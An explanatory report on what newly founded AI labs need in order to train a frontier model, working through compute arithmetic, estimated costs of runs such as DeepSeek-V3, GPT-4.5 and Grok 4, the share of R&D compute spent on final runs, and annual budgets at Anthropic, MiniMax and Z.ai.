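# Compute and talent in new frontier AI labs: what a small team needs to train a leading model

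## What does a newly founded AI lab need before it can train a leading model?

Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist until May 2024, founded the AI company Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Its only aim is to build a safe superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people. By September 2024 SSI had ten employees, no product and $1 billion from investors, which it planned to spend on computing power and on hiring top researchers, according to a Reuters report in Business Day. People close to the deal told Reuters that the investors had valued SSI at $5 billion. Sutskever and Levy took the scientific posts, and Gross took charge of computing power and fundraising.

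The billion came in cash rather than cloud computing credits, although much of it would have to be spent on computing power in some form, as Axios' *Ilya Sutskever's AI startup raises more than $1 billion* pointed out. The team was to stay small. In his founding announcement, which Quartz reprinted, Sutskever promised breakthroughs from "a small cracked team" ("cracked" is slang for extremely skilled).

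A neolab, or new lab, is investors' term for a research-led AI company, usually founded by people leaving a large lab, that raises large sums before it has anything to sell. Many new labs want to build a frontier model, one that is among the most capable in existence when it comes out. Building one takes a lot of computing power and people who are hard to find because of the way developers make such models.

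### From raw text to a working model

The first stage, and usually the largest, is pretraining. A neural network starts with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, set more or less at random. The training software feeds it trillions of tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and has it predict each next token, then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Researchers track progress by the pretraining loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A lower loss means better prediction. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that this simple process produces.

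A freshly pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers put it through post-training. They typically show the model examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts a task, such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing a bug in a program, a checker scores the attempt, and the software adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices that led to high scores more likely. The task, the checker and the tools the model may use make up an RL environment. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave helpfully and honestly.

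RL can greatly improve a model's capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to RL. A lab therefore has to be good at both pretraining and RL. Microsoft built its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch by first scaling up pretraining and then running RL for many thousands of steps (Microsoft AI, 2026).

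Running a finished model is called inference. A lab uses inference to answer customers' questions and to do research, because in RL the model has to generate every attempt before a checker can score it.

A new lab can take a shortcut by training its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation, or by starting from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. Microsoft AI rejected distillation for MAI-Thinking-1, arguing that imitated intelligence is faster to acquire but harder to steer. A new lab with little money may well choose distillation anyway.

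### Chips, clusters and FLOP

Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. Developers use specialised chips for it, mostly Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out thousands of these operations at once. Analysts commonly measure a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs with the same processing power. No single chip could train a frontier model in a human lifetime, so developers connect many thousands of them in a cluster. Each chip handles part of the model or part of the data, and the chips must keep exchanging results, so one slow connection or broken chip can hold up the rest.

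The unit of account is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. For the language models now in use, a good rule of thumb for pretraining is

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

counting only the parameters that are active for each token. A model with 500 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens of text thus needs about 10^26 FLOP. The largest training runs probably passed that level in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, which Inside Privacy summarises.

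An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the numerical precision common in training. A training run uses only part of that speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. If the share used, called utilisation, is 40%, then 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, which is nearly 8,000 years on one chip or a little over three months on 30,000. At $2 per chip-hour, renting the chips costs about $140 million, not counting failed runs or experiments.

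Developers accept such bills because more compute has tended to give better models. As a lab trains larger models on more data, pretraining loss falls along a smooth curve, a pattern known as scaling laws. The curve is roughly a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss that training can still remove by a similar fraction. A lab can therefore use small runs to forecast the results of a large one.

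More compute is not the only way to lower the loss. OpenAI has published losses for 13 of its models, all measured on the same body of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to them and found that the loss (log-perplexity) fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, so extra chips probably don't explain all of the acceleration. The obvious candidate for the rest is better methods, which come from researchers and, increasingly, from AI systems working for them. When SSI raised its first money, Sutskever told Reuters that "everyone just says, scaling hypothesis" and complained that nobody asked what they were scaling.

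### The inputs, and the two that founders name first

A lab that wants to train a leading model needs chips, electricity, people, data, software and money. Some of these are harder to get than others, and several come bundled.

A leading lab uses a lot of electricity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's computing fleet drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million average American homes, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years before. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Renting a working cluster includes the building, cooling and power supply along with the chips. A new lab that rents therefore gets chips and electricity in one purchase, and the word "compute" covers both.

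Building the software mostly takes skilled people's time. For example, Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, started Discovery Loop with three co-founders in August 2026. Within days of the launch, its staff had built their own version control, a distributed file system, a scheduler that decides which experiment runs on which machines, and a tool for writing code with AI. In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) credits this work with giving the company complete control over how and where its experiments run. By December 2026, Discovery Loop had 43 people and had just closed a first round of $1.2 billion to assemble a team and pursue its research. It had more than four times as many people as SSI did at the same stage, but still very few for the amount raised.

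A new lab needs money, data, compute and people. Compute for training and inference typically takes well over half of its spending, according to the venture capital firm Radical Ventures. The firm holds stakes in many such companies, so it sees their accounts but also has an interest in their reputation.

Researchers who can lead a large training run are also scarce. A run that ties up tens of thousands of chips for months is too expensive to repeat often, so the people in charge must choose the design, data mixture and training settings from small experiments, and must notice early when a run goes wrong. Much of that judgement comes from having done it before at one of a few companies. Leonis Capital, a Silicon Valley venture firm, guesses that only a few thousand people in the world could credibly lead a training effort near the frontier. In a report that appeared in Chinese translation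 as Sina Tech's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), the firm argues that capital can buy compute but cannot easily produce more such researchers. The figure is an investor's impression, not a count, but it helps explain why founders who have just raised a billion dollars talk about chips and hiring and hardly mention file systems.

Some investors think the list of compute and talent is out of date. Joshi, Faulkner and colleagues (2026), writing in *The Neolab Wild West* for NEA, a venture firm that has backed several new labs, see the scarce inputs of the RL era as specialised data, good environments and trustworthy checkers. RL works only when answers are scored correctly. In many fields scoring is expensive, and in others, such as testing whether a molecule binds to its target, someone must first build the measuring apparatus. They also cite work from Carnegie Mellon University in which a model trained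 on text from the relevant field before RL beat the same model with RL alone, by a wider margin on harder tasks. On this view, a lab that owns the data, the environment and the checker in one field would have an advantage that a richer competitor could not simply buy.

The argument is convincing for a lab that specialises in a field like new materials, where each measurement takes laboratory equipment and time. It seems weaker for a lab that wants a leading general model, except when it comes to proprietary data. Environments for coding and mathematics are mostly software that engineers build and chips run, so a shortage of them is largely a shortage of people and compute.

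### From five developers to a crowd of new labs

OpenAI started in 2015, bet on scaling a few years later, and had no mass-market product until it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Dario and Daniela Amodei and five other researchers left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. By Radical Ventures' count, the two companies raised a combined $5.3 billion between OpenAI's founding and ChatGPT's launch, a modest sum by 2026 standards.

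By 2024, five well-funded American developers dominated the field: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI. Their lead in compute was already large and kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI, which probably had the smallest fleet of the five, had around 615,000 by then. These estimates are rough (Google DeepMind's ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million), but even the low ends far exceed what a start-up can rent with its first funding round.

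In 2024, many investors had concluded that new model developers could no longer compete, and interest in funding them was waning. Several founders had left their start-ups for large technology companies. Radical Ventures dates the turn in funding to SSI's round. Over the next two years, dozens of new developers raised large sums, including Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI staff, and Reflection AI, founded by former DeepMind researchers.

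The number depends on the definition, and Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist writing in GeekWire, used a much narrower one than the investors did.

| Count | What it covers | Labs | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonis Capital, in Sina Tech, September 2026 | Research-led AI companies funded since 2024, including robotics and drug discovery | 119 | $94.3 billion |
| Radical Ventures, 2026 | Start-ups pursuing long-term technical breakthroughs, usually founded by researchers from leading labs or universities | more than 40 | $40 billion |
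| Etzioni, in GeekWire, 2026 | Labs valued above $1 billion with no commercial product on general sale | 12 | about $30 billion |

Leonis Capital's total is the broadest and includes companies with sales, such as the French developer Mistral, which discloses revenue of about $400 million a year. Only 16 of the 119 companies disclose any revenue. More than half of Etzioni's total, $16.2 billion, belongs to Project Prometheus, a company co-founded by Jeff Bezos, and the other eleven labs share a little over $13 billion.

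Money raised is a safer measure of a new lab's resources than valuation, because the lab can spend it on chips and salaries. Ineffable Intelligence, founded by the former DeepMind scientist David Silver, made headlines with a valuation of $5.1 billion. But it sold its shares in two steps, according to a Forbes article that Huxiu ran in Chinese as *没有产品、没有营收，这家AI公司如何做到51亿美元估值？* (2026). Investors first put in $11 million at a valuation of about $55 million, then roughly a month later $1.1 billion at $4 billion (both before counting the new money). The $5.1 billion valuation reflects only the second price.

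Most of these companies will never try to train a general-purpose model that could compete with those of the five large developers. Radical Ventures estimates total funding at $15 billion for new labs pursuing general intelligence by any approach, and nearly $400 billion for the established frontier labs.

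## What does one frontier training run cost?

A lab can calculate the cost of a training run from the number of operations it needs, how fast its chips will perform them in practice, and the price of an hour on one chip. Outsiders have to guess at least one of these numbers, and often all three, so estimates for the same model can easily differ by a factor of two. The final training run includes only the pretraining and post-training that produce the released model, so experiments and salaries are additional costs.

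### From operations to dollars

The 6 in the rule of thumb for pretraining, 6 × active parameters × training tokens, has a simple origin. To predict one token, the model uses each active parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, another four operations per parameter. Two more steps turn the number of operations into money:

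chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used this calculation to estimate the cost of training models from two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. They took an H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers, 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, and assumed that pretraining uses 15% to 35% of it. They also assumed a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The most expensive combination of these assumptions gives a cost nearly five times as high as the cheapest, even when the number of operations is known exactly.

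### DeepSeek-V3, a run with published accounts

Few developers publish enough to check the sums. The Chinese company DeepSeek did so in December 2024, in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model has 671 billion parameters but is a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. Just 37 billion parameters are active for any one token. With 14.8 trillion tokens of training data, pretraining took

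6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with the same peak speed but slower connections between chips. The company counted 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. The total was 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Pretraining took less than two months.

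The figure is plausible, though it startled many people when it came out. Dividing 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by 2.788 million chip-hours gives about 3.3 × 10^14 operations per second on each chip, or 33% of the 16-bit peak. That is near the top of Denain and Wu's range and believable for a careful team. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but let the chip work about twice as fast. The run used only about 17% of the 8-bit peak, so it did not need exceptional efficiency.

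Most of the saving came from the model's design. If all 671 billion parameters had been active for every token, the run would have needed 18 times as many operations and cost about $100 million at the same speed and price. DeepSeek's engineers also arranged the work so that chips could calculate while exchanging data, which matters a lot when the connections between them are slow.

The $5.6 million excludes earlier research and all the small experiments on architecture, algorithms and data, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* points out. The $2 per chip-hour is also an assumption, not a price that anyone paid. The $10,000 for post-training is so low partly because DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability into the model from its own R1 series, whose training almost certainly took more than 5,000 chip-hours.

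### A run 150 times larger

The largest training run with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI puts it at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 150 times DeepSeek-V3. Suppose a new lab wanted to do a run of that size on H100s, at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour:

5 × 10^26 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.25 × 3,600) ≈ 560 million chip-hours

560 million × $2 ≈ $1.1 billion

The lab would need about 260,000 chips to finish the run in 90 days. The first $1 billion that SSI raised would not have covered the run, even if SSI had spent none of it on experiments or pay.

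The cost of a training run depends heavily on utilisation and price. In the table, $1.70 is a rental price from October 2025, $2.74 is a rental price from October 2026, and $3.53 is the median advertised price in October 2026.

| Utilisation | Chip-hours | Chips for 90 days | At $1.70 | At $2.00 | At $2.74 | At $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 936 million | 433,000 | $1.6 billion | $1.9 billion | $2.6 billion | $3.3 billion |
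| 25% | 562 million | 260,000 | $1.0 billion | $1.1 billion | $1.5 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 35% | 401 million | 186,000 | $0.7 billion | $0.8 billion | $1.1 billion | $1.4 billion |

Raising utilisation from 25% to 35% saves about $320 million at $2 an hour. A few engineers who know how to keep a huge cluster busy can therefore save a lab far more on a single run than their salaries cost.

Two dollars an hour was a fair price for much of 2025, but it is out of date. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, found that one-year rental contracts for H100s rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, partly because of new labs' fundraising. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that by mid-October 2026 an index of actual deals stood at $2.74 and the median of 36 advertised prices at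 $3.53. These measures cover different kinds of contract, so the rise between them is only approximate. At $2.74, the run in the example would cost $1.5 billion, and DeepSeek-V3 would cost $7.6 million.

Newer chips, by contrast, lower the cost. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, shows that AI chips' performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023. It barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A lab that could buy Blackwells at those prices might do the run for little more than half what it would have cost on H100s bought in early 2024. A lab that rents chips saves less, because owners charge more for faster chips, especially when chips are scarce.

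A faster cluster shortens the run without making it cheaper. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. In principle, it could supply 560 million chip-hours in about 16 days.

### Two ways to estimate a run's cost

For years there were few concrete public estimates of training costs. In 2024 Stanford University's yearly AI Index report published a large set of them, made with Epoch AI from cloud rental prices. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) built on that work in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, with a more detailed account of hardware, energy and staff costs. They studied models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. Their 2024 summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, covers 45 models, and a later version of the paper covers 41.

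Their preferred method charges a training run for the value its hardware loses while the run is going on. New chips keep getting better for the same money, so old ones lose value at about the same pace, which the authors put at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. A chip is then worth about 72% of its starting value after twelve months. For a run much shorter than a year this gives roughly

amortised cost ≈ starting value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32,

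where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is 0.14 × ln 10. The starting value includes the chip's share of the server and the network. If that comes to $40,000, each hour of use costs about $1.47. Electricity is a separate item.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $40 million to train by this method, and Google's Gemini Ultra cost $30 million. Cottier and colleagues found that, on average, 44% of the money went on chips, 29% on the rest of the servers, 17% on the network and 9% on energy. The cost of frontier runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval: 2.0 to 2.9), doubling about every nine months.

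The second method, which the AI Index had used, multiplies the chip-hours by what a cloud company charged to rent the same type of chip at the time. Costs estimated this way grew at almost the same rate, 2.5 times a year, but were about twice as high on average.

The two methods give different figures because they count different expenses. A cloud price covers the building, the staff, the interest on borrowed money, the hours when nobody rents the chips, and a profit. The amortised figure excludes all of that and counts only the hours the run uses. The study also used public cloud prices, while large AI developers usually own their hardware or negotiate a private discount. Cottier and colleagues therefore think the cloud method overestimates what most frontier models cost their developers.

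The rental method is usually the right one for a new lab, because a lab that owns no chips has to pay someone else's overheads. But neither figure measures the money a lab needs up front. Buying the hardware that trained GPT-4 would have cost about $800 million, twenty times the amortised cost of the run.

Rental prices in 2026 also fit poorly with the assumption of steady depreciation. H100s first shipped in 2022, yet their rental price rose between late 2025 and late 2026. For that year, the formula probably overstated the cost of a training run for a company that owned its chips, while a company that rented them paid more than before.

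### The costliest runs with public estimates

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric means of these ranges gives about 185 million chip-hours and a cost of about $390 million. The cost would range from $130 million with every input at its low end to $1.2 billion with every input at its high end.

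Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, based on what xAI had said about Grok 3 and an assumption about how much the company scaled up. It priced those hours in two ways, at a rental price of about $2 an hour and by depreciation plus electricity, and got $490 million both times. In the earlier study, the two methods had differed by a factor of two. They probably agreed here partly because $2 was close to what a large customer paid in 2025, well below the public list prices of earlier years.

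Electricity was a small part of the cost. Each H100 drew about 1.3 kilowatts, including switches, cooling and other overheads, so at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity cost 10 to 26 cents an hour. The whole run used about 310 gigawatt-hours.

| Model | Released | Chip-hours | Estimated cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | not given | $40 million | Cottier and colleagues, amortised hardware plus energy |
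| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | not given | $30 million | Cottier and colleagues, amortised hardware plus energy |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 2.8 million | $5.6 million | DeepSeek's own count, $2 an hour |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 185 million | about $390 million | Middle of Epoch AI's ranges, rental price |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 246 million | $490 million | Epoch AI, rental and depreciation methods |

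These estimates are less certain than the round numbers suggest. If Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP and 246 million H100-hours, xAI's chips ran at 57% of their 16-bit peak, far above Denain and Wu's range. Either much of the run used 8-bit arithmetic or one of the two estimates is wrong. This high implied utilisation is also why the worked example, with the same number of operations, costs more than twice as much. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI lists 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a low-precision label, which over 185 million chip-hours implies a utilisation of only about 10%. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, even records marked "confident" are only accurate to within a factor of three, and those marked "speculative" to within a factor of thirty.

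Cottier and colleagues predicted that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027, which is now weeks away. Their trend, starting from GPT-4, implied about $310 million for July 2025, so Grok 4 was ahead of it. Since then, the highest publicly known cost has fallen behind the trend. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database month by month. In July 2026, the top figure was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, while the trend implied eighteen times.

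The most likely explanation is missing data. The leading developers no longer publish the size of their models or training sets, so the database tends to lack costs for the newest runs. What outsiders know about the developers' chips suggests larger runs. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and a run on 15% of them for 90 days would take 550 million chip-hours, or $1.1 billion at $2 per chip-hour. At least one developer has very probably done a billion-dollar run already, although nobody outside the companies can show it.

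Jeetu Patel, the president of the networking company Cisco, gave a higher figure of $3 billion to $5 billion for training a frontier model, according to *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Patel gave no method, and Cisco sells equipment to data centres. At $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, that sum would pay for 700,000 to 1.2 million of them to work on one model for 90 days, which is a large part of any developer's fleet. The figure seems more plausible as the cost of developing a model, including experiments, than as the cost of the final run.

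Executives have expected training costs to rise sooner than they did before. In April 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected somebody to spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in 2024, and only the very top of its estimated cost range is close to a billion dollars.

### Why the bill rises while computing gets cheaper

Training a model of a given quality gets cheaper every year, partly because chips improve. Their performance per dollar rises 49% a year, so the hardware cost of a given number of operations halves about every 1.7 years.

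Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to train a model. DeepSeek reported that V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had come out seven months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twelve times DeepSeek-V3's total. This estimate is also imprecise, and the comparison rests on benchmark scores that DeepSeek chose to report, so the true ratio could be quite different. Even so, the gap is hard to explain without some real gain in efficiency. Falling prices for running models also suggest such gains. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level.

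Frontier labs spend these savings on larger runs. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If each dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute each year, spending has to grow by 5 ÷ 1.49, or about 3.4 times a year. Epoch AI's own figure for the growth in training costs is 3.5 times a year. The 2024 study found slower growth, 2.4 times a year, probably because it went back to 2016 and included models of every kind. When Cottier and colleagues excluded models trained on Google's own chips, whose cost they could only estimate, their growth rate rose to about 3 times a year.

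If costs grow 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's $40 million, a frontier run would cost $1.1 billion at the start of 2027. If they grow 3.5 times a year, it would cost $4.7 billion. Much of the disagreement about what a frontier run costs today comes from assuming different growth rates.

Labs keep buying more compute because a frontier model has to be better than its rivals at release, and under scaling laws each similar reduction in loss takes a multiple of the compute needed for the previous one. A lab that used falling training costs to spend less would end up with last year's model at a lower price, which could be a reasonable product but wouldn't be at the frontier. In 2023, GPT-4 became the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 such models, and training one cost only tens of millions of dollars.

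Epoch AI identified Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. At 25% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $225 million. A new lab that spends this much on one run should therefore expect many other models to be trained at a similar scale.

The extra compute comes from larger clusters, longer runs and better chips. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, according to Epoch AI, but runs can't keep getting longer, because one that takes too long will lose to one that starts later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI thinks the growth of compute could slow after 2027 if training times stop growing. A lab that wants to keep up the pace after that will need even more chips at once.

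### What reinforcement learning does to the sum

The rule of six covers pretraining, where the text already exists. In reinforcement learning, the model must first generate its own training data. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter and training on it takes the usual 6, so each generated token used for training takes about 8 in total. Tokens in attempts that the lab discards still require about 2 each.

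A model with 100 billion active parameters might attempt a million problems 64 times each, generating 20,000 tokens per attempt. Generating all of those tokens and training on them would take about 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3.

The cost does not fall in proportion, because generation uses chips inefficiently. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip must fetch the parameters from memory. Fetching takes longer than the arithmetic, so much of the chip sits idle. Generating many attempts at once helps, but long attempts fill the memory, and the slowest can delay the rest. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix, which suggests how little outsiders know about the true figure. At 10% utilisation, the example takes 2.9 million chip-hours and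 costs $5.8 million, slightly more than all of DeepSeek-V3's training.

The effect is large on a frontier run. Suppose a lab divides 5 × 10^26 FLOP between pretraining at 25% utilisation and reinforcement learning at 10%, still at $2 an hour. If reinforcement learning gets a tenth of the operations, the total cost rises from $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion, and reinforcement learning accounts for 22% of it. With an even split, the total is almost $2 billion and reinforcement learning accounts for 71%.

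Post-training's share of compute has grown quickly. It took 0.2% of DeepSeek-V3's chip-hours. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, from o1 to the early version of o3, Epoch AI assumed that reinforcement learning added 1% to 30% to the compute used to train the underlying model. At the launch of Grok 4, xAI suggested, a little ambiguously, that it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. If so, an average utilisation of 57% is even harder to believe.

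This also makes costs harder to estimate from outside. An analyst who knows the size of a model and its training dataset can estimate its pretraining compute fairly well, but can't tell from the finished model how many tokens it generated during reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning, attempts at different problems don't depend on one another, so the chips that generate them don't need to be in one tightly connected cluster. This helps a small lab, which can spread the work over several rented sites or use chips that serve customers during the day and are mostly idle at night.

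## What does it cost to run a frontier lab for a year?

Before the final training run, a lab carries out many others, most of which produce nothing that anyone outside the lab will use. These earlier runs all count as R&D compute, and at the labs with usable figures they cost several times as much as the final runs. A founder who raises only enough money for the final run will therefore spend it all before that run starts.

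### What a lab runs before the final run

Most experiments start with small models. To test a new mixture of training data, for instance, a researcher trains two small models that differ only in the mixture and compares their losses. Most ideas don't help. Some help a small model but not a large one, so the lab runs scaling tests, repeating the promising experiments at several sizes to check whether the gain holds as compute grows.

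Suppose a lab tests a training recipe at 1/1000, 1/300, 1/100, 1/30 and 1/10 of the final run's compute. Together, the five tests use about 15% as much compute as the final run, and the largest accounts for two thirds of that. A lab that takes seven recipes through all five sizes has already spent as much as the final run will cost. Testing a recipe at only the three smallest sizes uses just 1.4% as much compute as the final run, so researchers who can recognise a bad idea early save their lab a lot of money.

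Labs also use chips to run models that write synthetic training data, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. A program or a second model then removes the bad examples, but the lab still pays for the computing used to generate them.

A lab also pays for runs that fail and for models it finishes but never releases, perhaps because they are no better than the previous one. Denain and Wu point out that experiments involve waiting between runs, failed jobs and debugging. A lab that rents its chips by the month pays for those hours too, even when the chips are idle.

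A newer research cost is the AI that researchers use in their work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. OpenAI can run these agents on its own models at cost, but a new lab without a good model has to buy them from a competitor at close to full price.

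### How much of the money reaches the final run

MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their listing documents included their spending on R&D compute. Both companies also publish most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the cost of the final training runs and compare it with that spending. They then compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

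| Developer | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

Denain and Wu matched each period of spending with the models released in a period one quarter later, because a lab pays for a model's development some months before the release. They then converted operations into dollars with the usual cost formula, and repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation and price. Each time, they used the same values for all of a company's models.

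These shares are rough estimates. For OpenAI, Epoch AI started from press reports of $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, the latter spread over "multiple years". It assumed two years, which makes $2 billion of research compute in 2024 and $5 billion in total. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years instead, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share would be 8%. The press reports drew on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.

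OpenAI's audited accounts, which leaked in 2026, offer a partial check on the $5 billion figure for R&D compute. According to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, the company spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024, including pay, which is more than enough to cover that figure. Even if the whole $7.81 billion had gone on compute, the final runs would have accounted for about 6% of it.

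The cost of the final runs is the less certain figure. GPT-4.5 accounts for about four fifths of it, and that model's estimated cost ranges from $130 million to $1.2 billion. The final runs' share would be roughly 4% at the low end and 26% at the high end.

MiniMax's high share depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose compute cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo family lowers the share to 12.2% (90% interval: 6.4% to 23.5%), but that is too low because they could subtract Hailuo's final runs but not the experiments behind them. The total is also uncertain, because Epoch AI's separate breakdown of company spending lists $142 million of R&D compute at MiniMax for only the first three quarters of 2025, slightly more than the $141 million Denain and Wu give for four quarters. If the true four-quarter figure was a third higher,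 the share would be about 17%.

Z.ai's reported amount covers only compute bought from other companies, not hardware it owns or leases, so the true share is probably a little lower. By Epoch AI's breakdown, Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute in the first half of 2025, which leaves about $33 million for the half-year before. Because spending grew more than fivefold in six months, matching it with models released two quarters later, rather than in the same period, could change the estimated share a lot.

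In principle, a lab that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments and have a higher share. MiniMax fits that idea, but Z.ai doesn't. Denain and Wu rightly draw no conclusion from three companies.

A final run's share of spending is also smaller than its share of FLOP. Engineers tune a final run to keep the chips busy, while experiments leave them idle more often, so a dollar spent on the final run buys more operations. If OpenAI's final runs had reached 35% utilisation and everything else 15%, the final runs would have taken 9.6% of the spending but about 20% of the FLOP.

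Even so, only large errors in the same direction would make the final run the main expense at any of the three. The finding also corrects earlier work. In 2024 Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, based mainly on evidence about GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B and BLOOM, an open model. The newer shares imply multiples of about 4 to 10. Part of the difference arises because a company's R&D bill for one year includes research for later and larger models, but labs probably also experiment more than they used to. Epoch AI argued that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

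### Whole budgets

A company also has to pay staff and serve customers. Epoch AI's breakdown covers the three developers for which it found enough data.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| R&D compute | $4.1 billion (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
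| Inference compute | $2.7 billion (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff | $2.9 billion (30%), including all other costs | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |
| Other | included under staff | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) |

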